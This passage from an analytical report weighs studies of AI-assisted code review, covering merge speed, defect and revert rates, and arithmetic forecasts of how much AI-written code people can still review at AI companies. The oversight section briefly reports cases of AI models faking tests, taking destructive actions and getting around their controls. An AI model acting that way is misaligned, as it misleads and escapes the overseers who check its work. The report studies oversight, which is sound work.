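The increase in human PRs didn't last either. It came almost entirely in the first month, then the number returned to its earlier level and eventually fell below that of the controls. Xu and colleagues think contributors were enthusiastic at first and later lost interest. But the spike could also come from how they date adoption, because Copilot's first review of a maintainer's PR can only fall in a month when there is a PR to review. Suppose a maintainer alternates between months with six PRs and months with none, an average of three. Copilot's first review has to fall in a six-PR month. The researchers leave out that first PR, but the month still has five, so the number of PRs appears to jump that month and collapse the next.

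The increase in bot PRs was steadier, so this explanation fits it less well. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, such as updating the outside software a project relies on, and only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors shifted work to bots once an AI was reviewing it. Projects that adopt an AI reviewer may instead be adding other automation at the same time.

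A robustness check raises further doubt about these results. It replaces the yes-or-no measure of adoption with the share of a maintainer's PRs that Copilot reviewed. The estimate for human PRs is 0.216 with a standard error of 0.234, which is far from significant, yet the paper marks it as significant at the 1% level. The estimate, the standard error or the significance marker must be wrong.

### Whether Copilot's reviews sped up merging

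To study time to merge, Xu and colleagues estimated how likely an open PR was to be merged at any given moment, compared with other PRs in the same repository. Compared with PRs without a Copilot review, this rate was 4.2% higher for human PRs that Copilot had reviewed and 21.5% lower for bot PRs that it had reviewed. If PRs without a Copilot review had a median wait of 24 hours and a constant merge rate, the median wait with a review would be about 23 hours for human PRs and 31 hours for bot PRs.

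The result for bots is weak evidence about the effect of Copilot reviews. The PRs without a Copilot review came from both people and bots, so the 21.5% figure mixes any such effect with the usual difference between bot and human PRs. Comparing bot PRs with and without a Copilot review would separate the two.

In a second model that takes size into account, Copilot-reviewed PRs of average size merged at a 15.7% higher rate. The advantage shrank by about 2% with each doubling of added lines. At that pace, it would disappear only for PRs about 130 times the average size, though the researchers emphasize that Copilot helps less with large changes. However, Copilot doesn't review every PR in these projects, and people may request its review when they are actively working on a change and want to merge it soon. Such PRs would merge faster anyway.

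Even if Copilot caused human PRs to merge faster, maintainers may not have spent less time on them. The change is small enough that slightly quicker replies from PR authors could explain it.

### Faster decisions in 207 projects

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied 1.02 million reviewed PRs from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into a period before AI review, one with reviewers based on language models (LLMs), and one with agents that can also look up project context and run tools. They then sorted the projects into three groups by how quickly AI review spread.

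| Adoption | Share of projects | PRs with an agent's review, last period | Days per 1,000 lines, first to last period | PRs with at least one "review smell," first to last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 36% | 8.5 to 6.0 | 84% to 86% (not significant) |
| Rapid, starting with LLM reviewers | 22% | 93% | 5.4 to 5.3 (not significant) | 84% to 88% |
| Rapid, starting with agents | 32% | 76% | 10.4 to 5.9 | 81% to 84% (not significant) |

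Decisions became faster in two of the three groups. Decision time did not change significantly in the group with the most AI review, which was already the fastest.

Zhong and colleagues measured speed by dividing the days from a PR's creation to the final decision by its size in thousands of lines. A 100-line PR decided in one day scores 10 days per 1,000 lines, and a 200-line PR decided in one day scores 5. Reviews can therefore appear twice as fast just because the changes are twice as long. In the two groups that sped up, the researchers found that agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. But PRs in those groups that an agent reviewed first, or that several agents reviewed, were less likely to stay open for more than two days. That measure doesn't divide by size, so at least some of the speedup appears to be real.

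It may still not be due to AI, since Awan found reviews getting faster even in repositories without visible agents.

Zhong and colleagues measure review quality using six warning signs called "review smells". A PR has a smell if the decision takes more than two days, the change exceeds 500 lines, reviewers request changes more than three times, the description is empty or doesn't link to any background, nobody besides the author reviews it, or one of its reviewers handles at least half of that author's PRs. None of these involves counting defects. More than 80% of PRs had at least one smell before any AI reviewer was in use, so the overall rate isn't much use for telling good reviews from bad ones.

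The last sign, called "Review Buddies," accounts for most of the difference between reviews with and without AI. It is meant to catch authors who always rely on the same colleague, but if a project has one bot review every PR, that bot automatically reviews at least half of every author's PRs. The share of PRs with this sign averaged 16% when only people reviewed and more than 50% when AI took part. Relying on a single AI model could narrow the range of problems that reviewers notice, but this measure can't show whether it did. The paper therefore provides little evidence that quality improved or declined.

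Its description of who commented when is more informative. When an LLM reviewer joined after a person had already commented, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two in reviews without AI. The AI may have added to the discussion people had to handle, or people may have called it in for difficult changes. When an agent reviewed first, or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75–95% of PRs. They posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment, such as "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me."

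In that case the agent seems to have replaced some human reading. But the person had tried to reproduce the bug, which takes more effort than approving a summary, and many other people who left short replies may have done similar work.

### Companies that tested their own reviewers

More favorable figures come from companies that built the tools. In *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), Kumar, Khare and colleagues at the Indian healthcare company Tata 1mg report that "PR review cycle time" fell by 31.8% among 300 engineers who used DeputyDev, an AI tool the company developed for reviewing and writing code.

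The 31.8% is the average of two overlapping reductions. From September 2024–February 2025 to March–August 2025, the average cycle time fell by 33.8%, from 150.5 hours to 99.6, and the review time within it fell by 29.8%, from 128.8 hours to 90.5.

Neither figure measures the effect of introducing an automated reviewer, because DeputyDev was already reviewing PRs in the first period. The company had turned it on for all repositories in September 2024 and added code generation in March 2025. The paper nevertheless calls the first six months "pre-deployment." It also mentions "process optimization interventions" between the two periods, which could have shortened reviews without help from AI. Kumar and colleagues compare heavy and light users' code output but give no review times for a group without the tool.

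An earlier experiment at the company is better evidence. Khare, Saini and colleagues (*DeputyDev*, 2025) divided PRs into three equal groups for a month in the summer of 2024. DeputyDev reviewed one group, and the other two were controls. The final analysis covered 721 PRs.

| Group | Average review time | Median review time |
|---|---|---|
| With DeputyDev | 198 hours | 25 minutes |
| First control group | 240 hours | 46 minutes |
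| Second control group | 278 hours | 47 minutes |

The averages may differ by chance. The two control groups got the same treatment, but their averages differ by 39 hours, almost as much as the 42 hours between DeputyDev's group and the first control group. A few PRs that stay open for weeks can shift an average that much. The medians are more convincing because those of the control groups nearly match, and that of DeputyDev's group is about 20 minutes faster.

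That is still a saving in elapsed time, which could come from quick feedback to authors or from reviewers reading less. The researchers also excluded the largest quarter of PRs, so the experiment doesn't cover the changes that reviewers complain about most. Tata 1mg now sells DeputyDev to other companies.

Atlassian's results are similar. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), who all hold positions at Atlassian, evaluated the company's automated reviewer in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*. Atlassian reports that in the year-long evaluation, which covered more than 1,900 repositories, the development cycle was 30.8% faster and people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. They may have written fewer comments because the tool had already raised the routine points, or because they were examining the code less closely.

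*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied an earlier, less successful deployment at the home-appliance maker Beko, which introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4 Turbo in 22 repositories. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary, review time may have increased, even though developers resolved a large share of the tool's comments.

### Feeling faster without catching up

Of the reviewers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 68% said using AI made their reviews faster and 11% said it made them slower, while 78% said it improved quality and 4% said it reduced it. If the majority is right, reviewers who use AI should have less trouble keeping up.

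To test whether AI reviewers relieve human reviewers, the researchers used four measures: whether and how often respondents had used AI for review, and whether and how often they had seen AI-written comments on PRs they reviewed. None of the four was linked to less difficulty keeping up, or to a smaller increase in difficulty since AI-assisted coding began. People who had used AI for review reported somewhat more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16).

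The most likely reason AI users have a heavier review load is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee had built a review agent after realizing that reviews could otherwise take up eight hours a day. If AI saves its users two hours a week, and people with 12 hours of weekly reviews adopt it while those with 6 don't, the users will spend 10 hours and the others 6. AI use would then be associated with a heavier load even though it helped everyone who adopted it.

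The test also included few non-users. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for review, and only 1% had no experience of it. People who still avoid it may do so because they review very little. The result makes it unlikely that AI had solved the problem of volume at this company, but given these limits, it doesn't show that AI review is useless.

Respondents may also have overestimated how much faster they had become, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Checking the tool's output takes time too. When AI-written comments appeared on PRs that respondents were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid, 56% dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and only 4% mostly ignored the comments.

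### How many real defects they find

How much code review people can safely hand over to automated tools depends on what the tools catch. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine automated reviewers on 174 PRs from open-source Python projects. They took bugs that the projects had later fixed, traced each one to the PR that had apparently introduced it, and tested whether the reviewers could find it there.

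The best systems found about a third of the bugs. The two strongest found 46% and 49% of the severe bugs and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% overall.

The projects had merged all of these PRs, so whatever human review there was had already missed every bug in the test. The test therefore doesn't show that people are better than the tool at finding bugs, and finding a third of them would make the tool useful as a second check. But the test leaves out bugs that people caught before merging, so it can't show what a project would lose if the tool replaced human reviewers.

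The test is easier in some ways than ordinary work. The researchers used an AI model to filter out bugs that a reviewer couldn't have inferred from the code. The bugs and their fixes were also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. On the other hand, the strongest model tested was GPT-5.2, and newer ones probably find more. *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, published in March 2026, reports a similar result on different tasks, of which the tools solved about 40%.

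False alarms are harder to count because people disagree about which review comments are worth making. Pereira and colleagues used AI models to rate whether each comment was useful, and checked one of the models against three expert developers on 60 comments. Its ratings matched the experts' majority view 72% of the time. The experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is full agreement.

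Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, analyzed developers' replies to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used automated reviewer, in 239 projects up to September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, accepted 36.4% and discussed the rest. Of the comments about how the code functions, rather than how easy it is to maintain, they rejected 35.8% as invalid. That is the closest figure to a false-alarm rate, although "invalid" also covers comments that were redundant or outside the scope of the change.

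These rates probably make the tool look worse than it was. Developers had replied to only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects, and they had more reason to reply when they disagreed, since they could fix the code without answering when they agreed. One of the four researchers also co-wrote Atlassian's paper on its competing tool. CodeRabbit cites an outside benchmark by the company Martian, which covered about 300,000 PRs in January and February 2026 and found that 49.2% of CodeRabbit's comments led to a code change. The tool may also have improved by then, since Lin and colleagues found that acceptance was rising.

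A code change isn't always an improvement. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), the study that found more rounds of review on AI-generated code, developers adopted suggestions from people more often than those from AI agents. The AI suggestions they did adopt added more code and complexity on average than the human ones. None of the review-time figures include the work of maintaining that extra code.

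A tool can also write useful comments and still miss most bugs. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it found fewer than one in ten of the known bugs. They recommend testing a tool on known defects before relying on it, and using even the best tools to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged.

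## Whether more defects get past review

Human and automated reviewers both miss some faults. How many faults reach users in a month depends on three quantities:

escaped defects = number of PRs × defects per PR × share of those defects that review misses

The example below uses invented numbers. It assumes that a quarter of escaped defects lead developers to revert the PR responsible.

| | Before | Twice as many PRs | Twice as many PRs, better code, weaker review |
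|---|---|---|---|
| PRs a month | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Defects per PR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Share that review misses | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Escaped defects | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Reverts | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Reverts as a share of PRs | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If only the number of changes doubles, the revert rate stays at 2% but twice as many faults reach users. Each change is no riskier than before, and users also get twice as many improvements, but someone has to deal with 80 more faults a month. The revert rate can also stay at 2% if the code improves while reviewers become less thorough, so a flat rate is poor evidence that review still works.

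At the company that set out to double its output, the total number of PRs rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. To keep the number of escaped defects constant, escaped defects per PR would have had to fall by about two-thirds. People there were commenting on a smaller share of changes, so that drop would have had to come mostly from better code or from the automated reviewers.

### Faults in the submitted code

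In December 2025, CodeRabbit announced that AI-written code contains about 1.7 times as many issues as human code. Its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* covers 470 open-source PRs, 320 with an AI co-author and 150 written by people alone. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per PR and the human group 6.45, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*.

CodeRabbit sells automated code review and used its own product to count the issues. The tool's findings are unconfirmed, and developers elsewhere rejected more than a third of its comments about how code functions. False alarms wouldn't distort the ratio if they were equally common in both groups, but a difference in PR size would. At the company with the PR target, He and colleagues found that the median AI-labelled PR changed 66 lines and the median unlabelled one 41, a ratio of 1.6. If the PRs in CodeRabbit's sample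 differed as much in size, that could explain nearly all of the extra issues. According to ITPro, CodeRabbit also admitted that it was hard to double-check who had written the code.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared commits by agents and humans in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified agents' commits by the names and signatures that agents leave, and ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns without executing it. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per changed line as human commits, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe warnings. They also introduced 1.10 times as many known vulnerabilities through outside software packages, per changed line in the files that list those packages.

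This suggests that agents' code is only slightly worse per line overall, but that the gap is wider for serious security problems. As in other studies, unlabelled AI code in the human group probably narrows the measured gap. These commits had already entered the projects, so the warnings reflect what was left after any review. If reviewers caught more problems in agents' changes than in colleagues', that would also have narrowed the gap.

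### Faults that remain in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits with a visible trace of one of five AI tools, from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran checking programs on the files before and after each commit. They counted a problem as introduced by AI if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Of these, 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Another 6% were errors that can make a program fail, and nearly 5% were security problems. The errors came from only 1,650 commits, or about one in 180. In one of them, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it. The program crashed when it reached that line, and the maintainer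 took more than three weeks to fix it. A similar mistake by the agent Devin in the Firecrawl project lasted 42 days.

AI-written commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 compared with 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). Most of the problems that disappear may therefore disappear early, although the older ones also came from earlier tools. Some of the early fixes may have happened during review. The researchers analyzed individual commits on all branches, so a fault that an author fixed at a reviewer's request would count as introduced and resolved, even though it never got past review.

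The study has no comparison group of human-written code, because Liu and colleagues doubted they could reliably identify commits made without AI. The 22.7% figure therefore can't show whether problems last longer in AI-written code than in human-written code. The checking programs look for known patterns, so they can find an undefined variable, for example, but not a discount applied to the wrong customers.

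*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) does have a comparison group, but it compares whole projects. The study matched 806 repositories that had added a settings file for Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar ones that had not. Using difference-in-differences, it estimates that adopting Cursor increased warnings from a code-checking program by 30% and code complexity, a score for how hard the code's logic is to follow, by 42%. Added lines of code rose to several times their usual level in the first month, but that gain was gone after two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity remained.

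Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. In a second model that held codebase size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. (The figure in the paper's discussion is 25%, but the estimate in its table corresponds to 9%.) For warnings, the result resembles the example in which only the volume doubles, since there were many more lines but about as many warnings per line as before.

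The researchers' model also links growing complexity to slower work later. But they estimate that complexity would have to triple to cancel out the speed gained from Cursor, so they suspect that many developers stopped using the tool. *Echoes of AI*, the experiment on later changes to AI-assisted code, found no clear disadvantage for the developers who made those changes, but its code came from short tasks rather than months of accumulated work.

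The Cursor study provides little evidence about what review would have caught, because many of its projects probably had almost no review. The median project that adopted Cursor had three contributors and had received 18 PRs in its history.

### How soon developers rewrite agents' code

Another way to look for defects is to track how soon someone changes merged lines. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, using a sample of about 110,000 open-source PRs from June to August 2025. They found that code from five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Jules and Devin) was rewritten more than code from people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) also reports that files and functions added by agents changed more often and much sooner than those added by people.

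According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), Popescu and colleagues measured survival by checking whether every line added in a PR's first commit was still intact at three points, the last of them three weeks later. People's commits passed this test slightly more often than any agent's. Because the measure starts from a PR's first commit, some of the early rewriting may be ordinary revision before the merge. People who work with agents may also prefer to submit a rough version and improve it in quick steps, which would shorten the code's survival even if nothing was wrong with it.

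The re-analysis by Rahman and colleagues shows how much such results depend on method. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged PRs and compared agents' code with human code in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Devin works more independently, and developers changed its code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when each line counted as separate evidence. But one commit often changes hundreds of lines in the same project. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 differences remained significant, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. They found no difference for Devin when they compared code within the same repository.

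Counting only the changes that fix bugs is more useful than counting all changes. Xia and Miller found that developers and agents together changed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written lines. But the rate of corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher for agent-written lines, with a 95% interval from 5% to 112%. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

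Xia and Miller identified corrective changes using rules based on file types and the wording of commit messages, and used a language model to classify unclear cases. Their labels agreed almost perfectly with one researcher's on a sample of 100 commits. But when Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result depended on the labelling method. Keyword rules matched human labels much less well than language models did, and developers appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code only under the keyword rules. It is plausible that agents' code gets more bug fixes, but the 49% figure is uncertain.

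### Fixes traced to a merged change

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) provides the most direct count of defects that got past review. For each merged PR in a set from popular open-source repositories in the first half of 2025, the researchers looked for a later PR that was labelled as a fix, edited at least one of the same substantive files and merged within 30 days. A language model then read both PRs and judged whether the later one repaired something the earlier one had introduced. One of the researchers rechecked a sample of the fixes the model had identified and found that 90% were correct.

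| | Agents' PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Merged PRs followed for 30 days | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.7% | 2.3% |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' PRs (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Only about one in six possible fixes repaired the earlier PR, which is a good reason to distrust looser measures, such as the count of follow-up fixes at the company with the PR target.

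At these rates, if a project that merges 100 human PRs a month adds 100 from agents, the expected number of verified fixes rises from 2.3 to 6.0. If the agent PRs were as reliable as the human ones, the number would still double to 4.6, so more of the increase comes from the added volume than from the agent PRs' lower reliability.

The true number of escaped defects is higher, because the count misses faults that nobody noticed within a month and repairs made in other files. The comparison between agents and people also doesn't adjust for the size or type of the change, and it may be affected by when developers fix their mistakes. About 70% of the fixes to agents' PRs came from the same agent, and a developer using an agent may merge quickly and repair the code an hour later. That mistake is counted, but it wouldn't be if a developer working by hand had found it before submitting.

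The study also doesn't show what share of defects reviewers missed, which would require knowing how many there were before review. Combining two studies gives little more than a guess that reviewers miss about the same share in agents' and humans' PRs. Agents' PRs had 1.7 times as many faults as humans' when submitted and 1.6 times as many after merging, but the 1.7 counts issues flagged by an automated tool in a different set of projects. Many agents' PRs in public projects also have no recorded review, so some of these faults were merged without review.

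### Whether closer review goes with fewer faults

Across all the repositories that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, agents' PRs that later needed a verified fix had spent slightly less time in review and had received fewer reviews and comments than those that didn't. This would be expected if lighter review lets more faults through.

The pattern reversed when the researchers compared PRs within the same repository and adjusted for the number of files. A PR with ten times as many reviews and comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Review time no longer made a significant difference.

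Difficult changes attract more reviews and comments and also fail more often, and counting files adjusts for difficulty only crudely. The pattern across repositories has a similar weakness, because projects that review lightly may also test less or have less experienced contributors. Neither result can show how many bugs another hour of review would have prevented.

Xia and Miller compared projects instead of individual PRs. For each of 177 projects, they estimated how much faster agents' code changed after merging than human code did, then looked for project characteristics that might explain the difference. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of PRs merged without any review was associated with about a 6% increase in the ratio of the two rates of change, with a 95% interval from barely above zero to about 12%.

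This result fits the idea that unreviewed code needs more work later, but the measure includes every kind of rewriting, not just bug fixes. The researchers also chose the six characteristics in their model after exploring the data, which makes this borderline result less reliable. Together, the six explain only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller write that limited testing, like missing review, tended to go with more rewriting, but in their table, projects that changed more test files had, if anything, more rewriting of agents' code.

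None of these studies links how closely people reviewed a change to outages in production. That would require a company's incident records, with each outage traced to the change that caused it, and public repositories don't contain those records.

### Why revert and incident figures disagree

Reverts stayed flat as a share of PRs at the company with the PR target, but Faros reports a sharp rise in incidents among its customers, and DORA's respondents link AI use with less stable releases. ITPro cites a report by the company Cortex in which PRs per author rose by 20% and incidents per PR by about 23%. If both figures describe the same teams, incidents per author rose by nearly half.

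Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a share with a count. At the company with the PR target, the revert share was flat, but the model's estimates imply 1.4 times as many reverts per developer, and the number of authors grew to about 1.5 times what it had been. Together, these would make roughly twice as many reverts in total, a larger increase than the 58% in monthly incidents that Faros reports. A flat revert share is therefore consistent with many more problems for on-call engineers.

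However, Cortex's figure and the more plausible reading of Faros's data both suggest that incidents per PR rose, which dilution can't explain. Larger PRs might explain it, because a change with more lines has more places to go wrong. In Faros's 2026 data, the average PR grew by 51%, while incidents per PR rose by about 36% on the more plausible reading, so incidents per changed line may have fallen.

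Teams may also have become less inclined to revert. Reverting a large PR removes its working code along with the faulty code, while an agent can often write a fix in minutes. At the company with the PR target, bug-fix PRs per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, and the number of bug fixes per revert nearly doubled. This is consistent with developers fixing faulty changes that they used to revert.

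We would also expect this if AI tools were finding old bugs. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI-written commits removed existing problems on a large scale, and some of the extra bug fixes at the company with the PR target may also be fixes to old bugs. The same uncertainty affects another of Xia and Miller's results. They found that when agents had written 10 percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were 8% higher. They don't mention adjusting for the calendar month, so a general increase in bug-hunting during the year could have produced this link. Finding old bugs could explain more bug tickets and bug fixes, but not a rise in production incidents, because it should reduce outages.

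Short follow-up probably matters less than it seems. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so a one-week follow-up misses many faults. Missing them would bias a comparison between AI-written and human code only if their faults took different amounts of time to appear. Xia and Miller found no sign of such a difference. The gap in corrective changes opened soon after merging, and the curves for AI-written and human code then ran roughly parallel.

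Developers may also give AI the easier tasks, which would make its code look more reliable than it would be on equally hard tasks. He and colleagues acknowledge that safer changes may be more likely to get the AI label at the company they studied. This could hide a difference between labelled and unlabelled PRs, but it can't explain why the company-wide revert share stayed flat, because that figure includes both.

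## What the data mean for forecasts of human oversight

The companies that build AI models now use those models to write most of their own code. Human review is one of the checks on that code, and a fault that reviewers miss can end up in the next model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the company may never notice such a flaw, and that fixing one is expensive because the model has to be trained again. Some faults are not accidental. They cite cases in which AI models faked tests, took destructive actions or got around the controls on them. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so safety rules that apply only at public release come too late to cover this work.

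An oversight forecast predicts how much AI output people will examine in the future, and how closely. The best available data for making one come from studies of ordinary software companies, but AI companies have also made some statements of their own.

### What AI companies say about review

Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as its staff do, they will stop writing code and only review it. It predicts that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if they can't keep up with Claude. Later on the same page, the company writes that human code review already "has become a new bottleneck". It doesn't report waiting times, review hours or the share of code that humans review, so outsiders can't tell how much review slows development.

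Anthropic has responded with more automation, and a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. In Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, similarly describes a team of Claude instances as the answer to the review constraint. When Anthropic tested its reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, since those bugs had all reached production. But the result doesn't include false alarms, and it can't show how many bugs the tool would miss that people used to catch.

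Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, and it treats this as evidence that the code works. Better models probably explain much of the decline, but people who look less closely will also intervene less.

Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They object that a person can do all three without understanding the code.

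The evidence about OpenAI is more anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote one of its researchers, Daniel Selsam, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first produced, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. These are personal remarks, not company figures. Newman and colleagues also name OpenAI and StrongDM as companies that have built software "factories" where agents work with little or no human involvement.

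Google describes its AI-generated code as approved by engineers. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. This figure does not measure how much of the code humans reviewed, because someone can steer an agent without reading its code, and a change that needed no steering may still have been reviewed carefully.

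### A forecast from reviewers' hours

None of these companies publishes how much time people spend reading each change, but simple arithmetic sets a ceiling on it. Suppose developers submit N pull requests a month and people review a share c of them, spending t minutes on each one they review. If there are R reviewers with h minutes each, then N × c × t can't exceed R × h, so

c × t ≤ R × h / N.

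Average human reading time per PR, counting unreviewed PRs as zero, is total reading time divided by the number of PRs. At the company that set out to double its output, the number of PRs grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times. If reviewers had no spare time for review and their hours stayed the same, average reading time per PR had to fall to 1.5/3.1, or about 48%, of its old value.

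Some of that reduction came from leaving PRs unreviewed. Human review coverage fell from 89% to 68%, which is 76% of its old value. The time per reviewed PR therefore had to fall to about 63% of its old value (0.48/0.76), so a review that used to take 30 minutes would take 19.

This is an illustration, since nobody recorded the minutes spent on review. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. The last two columns show two ways of using the same hours.

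| Assumption | Average reading time per PR | Time per reviewed PR, if coverage falls to 68% | Coverage, if time per reviewed PR stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume 3.1 times, reviewers 1.5 times, same hours each | 48% of old value | 63% of old value | 43% |
| The same, but each reviewer spends 25% more hours | 60% | 79% | 54% |
| The same, but each reviewer spends 58% more hours | 76% | 100% | 68% |
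| Volume 3.1 times, reviewers 2 times, same hours each | 65% | 84% | 57% |
| Volume 6.2 times, reviewers 1.5 times, same hours each | 24% | 32% | 22% |

The third row is plausible for a company where agents have freed people from typing. Someone who reviewed for 8 hours a week would have to review for almost 13. If reviewers had initially been using only 70% of the hours they could give to review, average reading time would have had to fall only to 69% of its earlier level.

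Longer changes make the outlook for human oversight worse. The median PR at this company grew from 35 lines to 61, so if reviews took 63% as long as before, review time per line would have fallen to roughly 36% of its earlier level.

At Anthropic, merged code per engineer rose eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, so a similar calculation doesn't need the number of staff. If engineers on average spent the same hours on review in both periods, the average merged line got at most an eighth of the human reading time available per line in 2024. If they tripled their review hours, it got at most three-eighths. Some of the extra lines may need little reading, but it is hard to see how people could still be reading the average line as closely as in 2024.

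A forecast requires assumptions about growth rates. If PR volume doubles every year and total review hours grow by 20%, the review time available per PR falls by 40% a year (1.2/2 = 0.6). A team that reviews 89% of its PRs for 30 minutes each starts with an average of about 27 minutes per PR, counting those it doesn't review, and has less than 6 after three years. It could then spend 30 minutes on each of about a fifth of its PRs, or six and a half minutes on each of 89% of them. The calculation limits total review time but doesn't determine how the team will divide it, or whether the team will use all of it.

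### Brake or gate

Forecasters disagree about what will happen when people don't have enough time to review all the code that AI writes. If reviewers insist on reading every change as closely as before, code will wait for review and development will slow to their speed. If they respond to the pressure by reading less of the code, development will continue at nearly full speed. At AI companies, the first outcome would slow progress toward more powerful models and leave more time for safety work, while the second would mean that people know less and less about how those models are built.

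Anthropic predicted that human review would become a bottleneck, but its own figures don't fit that prediction well. Merged code per engineer increased eightfold, so any delays from review did not prevent a large increase in output.

The company with the PR target is the clearest case of a gate. With unchanged standards, 1.5 times as many reviewers could have handled about 1.5 times as many PRs, or somewhat more if they had time to spare. But He and colleagues found that PR volume tripled while the share merged stayed essentially flat, so the number of merged PRs roughly tripled too. They warn against taking the flat merge rate as a sign of quality, because a PR needed less human scrutiny to merge than before.

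Review slowed merging there for a while, until the company let more changes skip human review. Its data can therefore support either forecast, depending on the month and on whether one looks at the changes that people still read closely or at everything that was merged.

The best evidence that review acts as a brake comes from the hundreds of firms that Chen and Stratton studied, where finished work rose much less than the number of PRs. These firms apparently moved enough labor from coding to review that average reading time per PR didn't have to fall. That is manageable when PRs increase by a third. If PRs triple, review labor has to triple to maintain that average, so people who already spend a fifth of their time on review would have to spend three-fifths.

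Which forecast comes true may therefore depend on how much the number of PRs increases, with review slowing work down at first and loosening later. However, the company where PRs tripled also had a target for merged PRs, which may be why review loosened there. Evidence from the public repositories of organizations that develop AI is mixed, since human review coverage held up outside the most automated accounts but comments per line fell.

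The effect of a review rule probably also depends on who can change it. A company can relax its own review policy as soon as the queue becomes a problem, but it can't relax a regulator's requirement. AI companies mostly set their own review policies and compete on speed, so without outside rules they seem more likely to loosen review than to let it slow them down for long.

### When checking is worth the time

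Checking less can be the right choice, because reviewers have other uses for their time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how much checking is worthwhile. Its title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

In the model, an AI draft contains a serious defect with probability q. If there is one, the time it takes to find it varies randomly around an average of κ minutes. The chance that a worker still hasn't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Repairing a defect takes R minutes if the worker finds it, but costs c minutes later if it escapes. The worker should choose V to minimize the expected total,

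V + q × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R + q × e^(−V/κ) × c.

One more minute of checking pays for itself as long as q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ is greater than 1. Solving for the point where it equals 1 gives the best checking time,

V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If the error rate q is below the threshold q†, the worker shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped defect results in a loss of 600 minutes. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The worker should check for about 12 minutes if the error rate is 10%, and for less than one minute if it is 1%.

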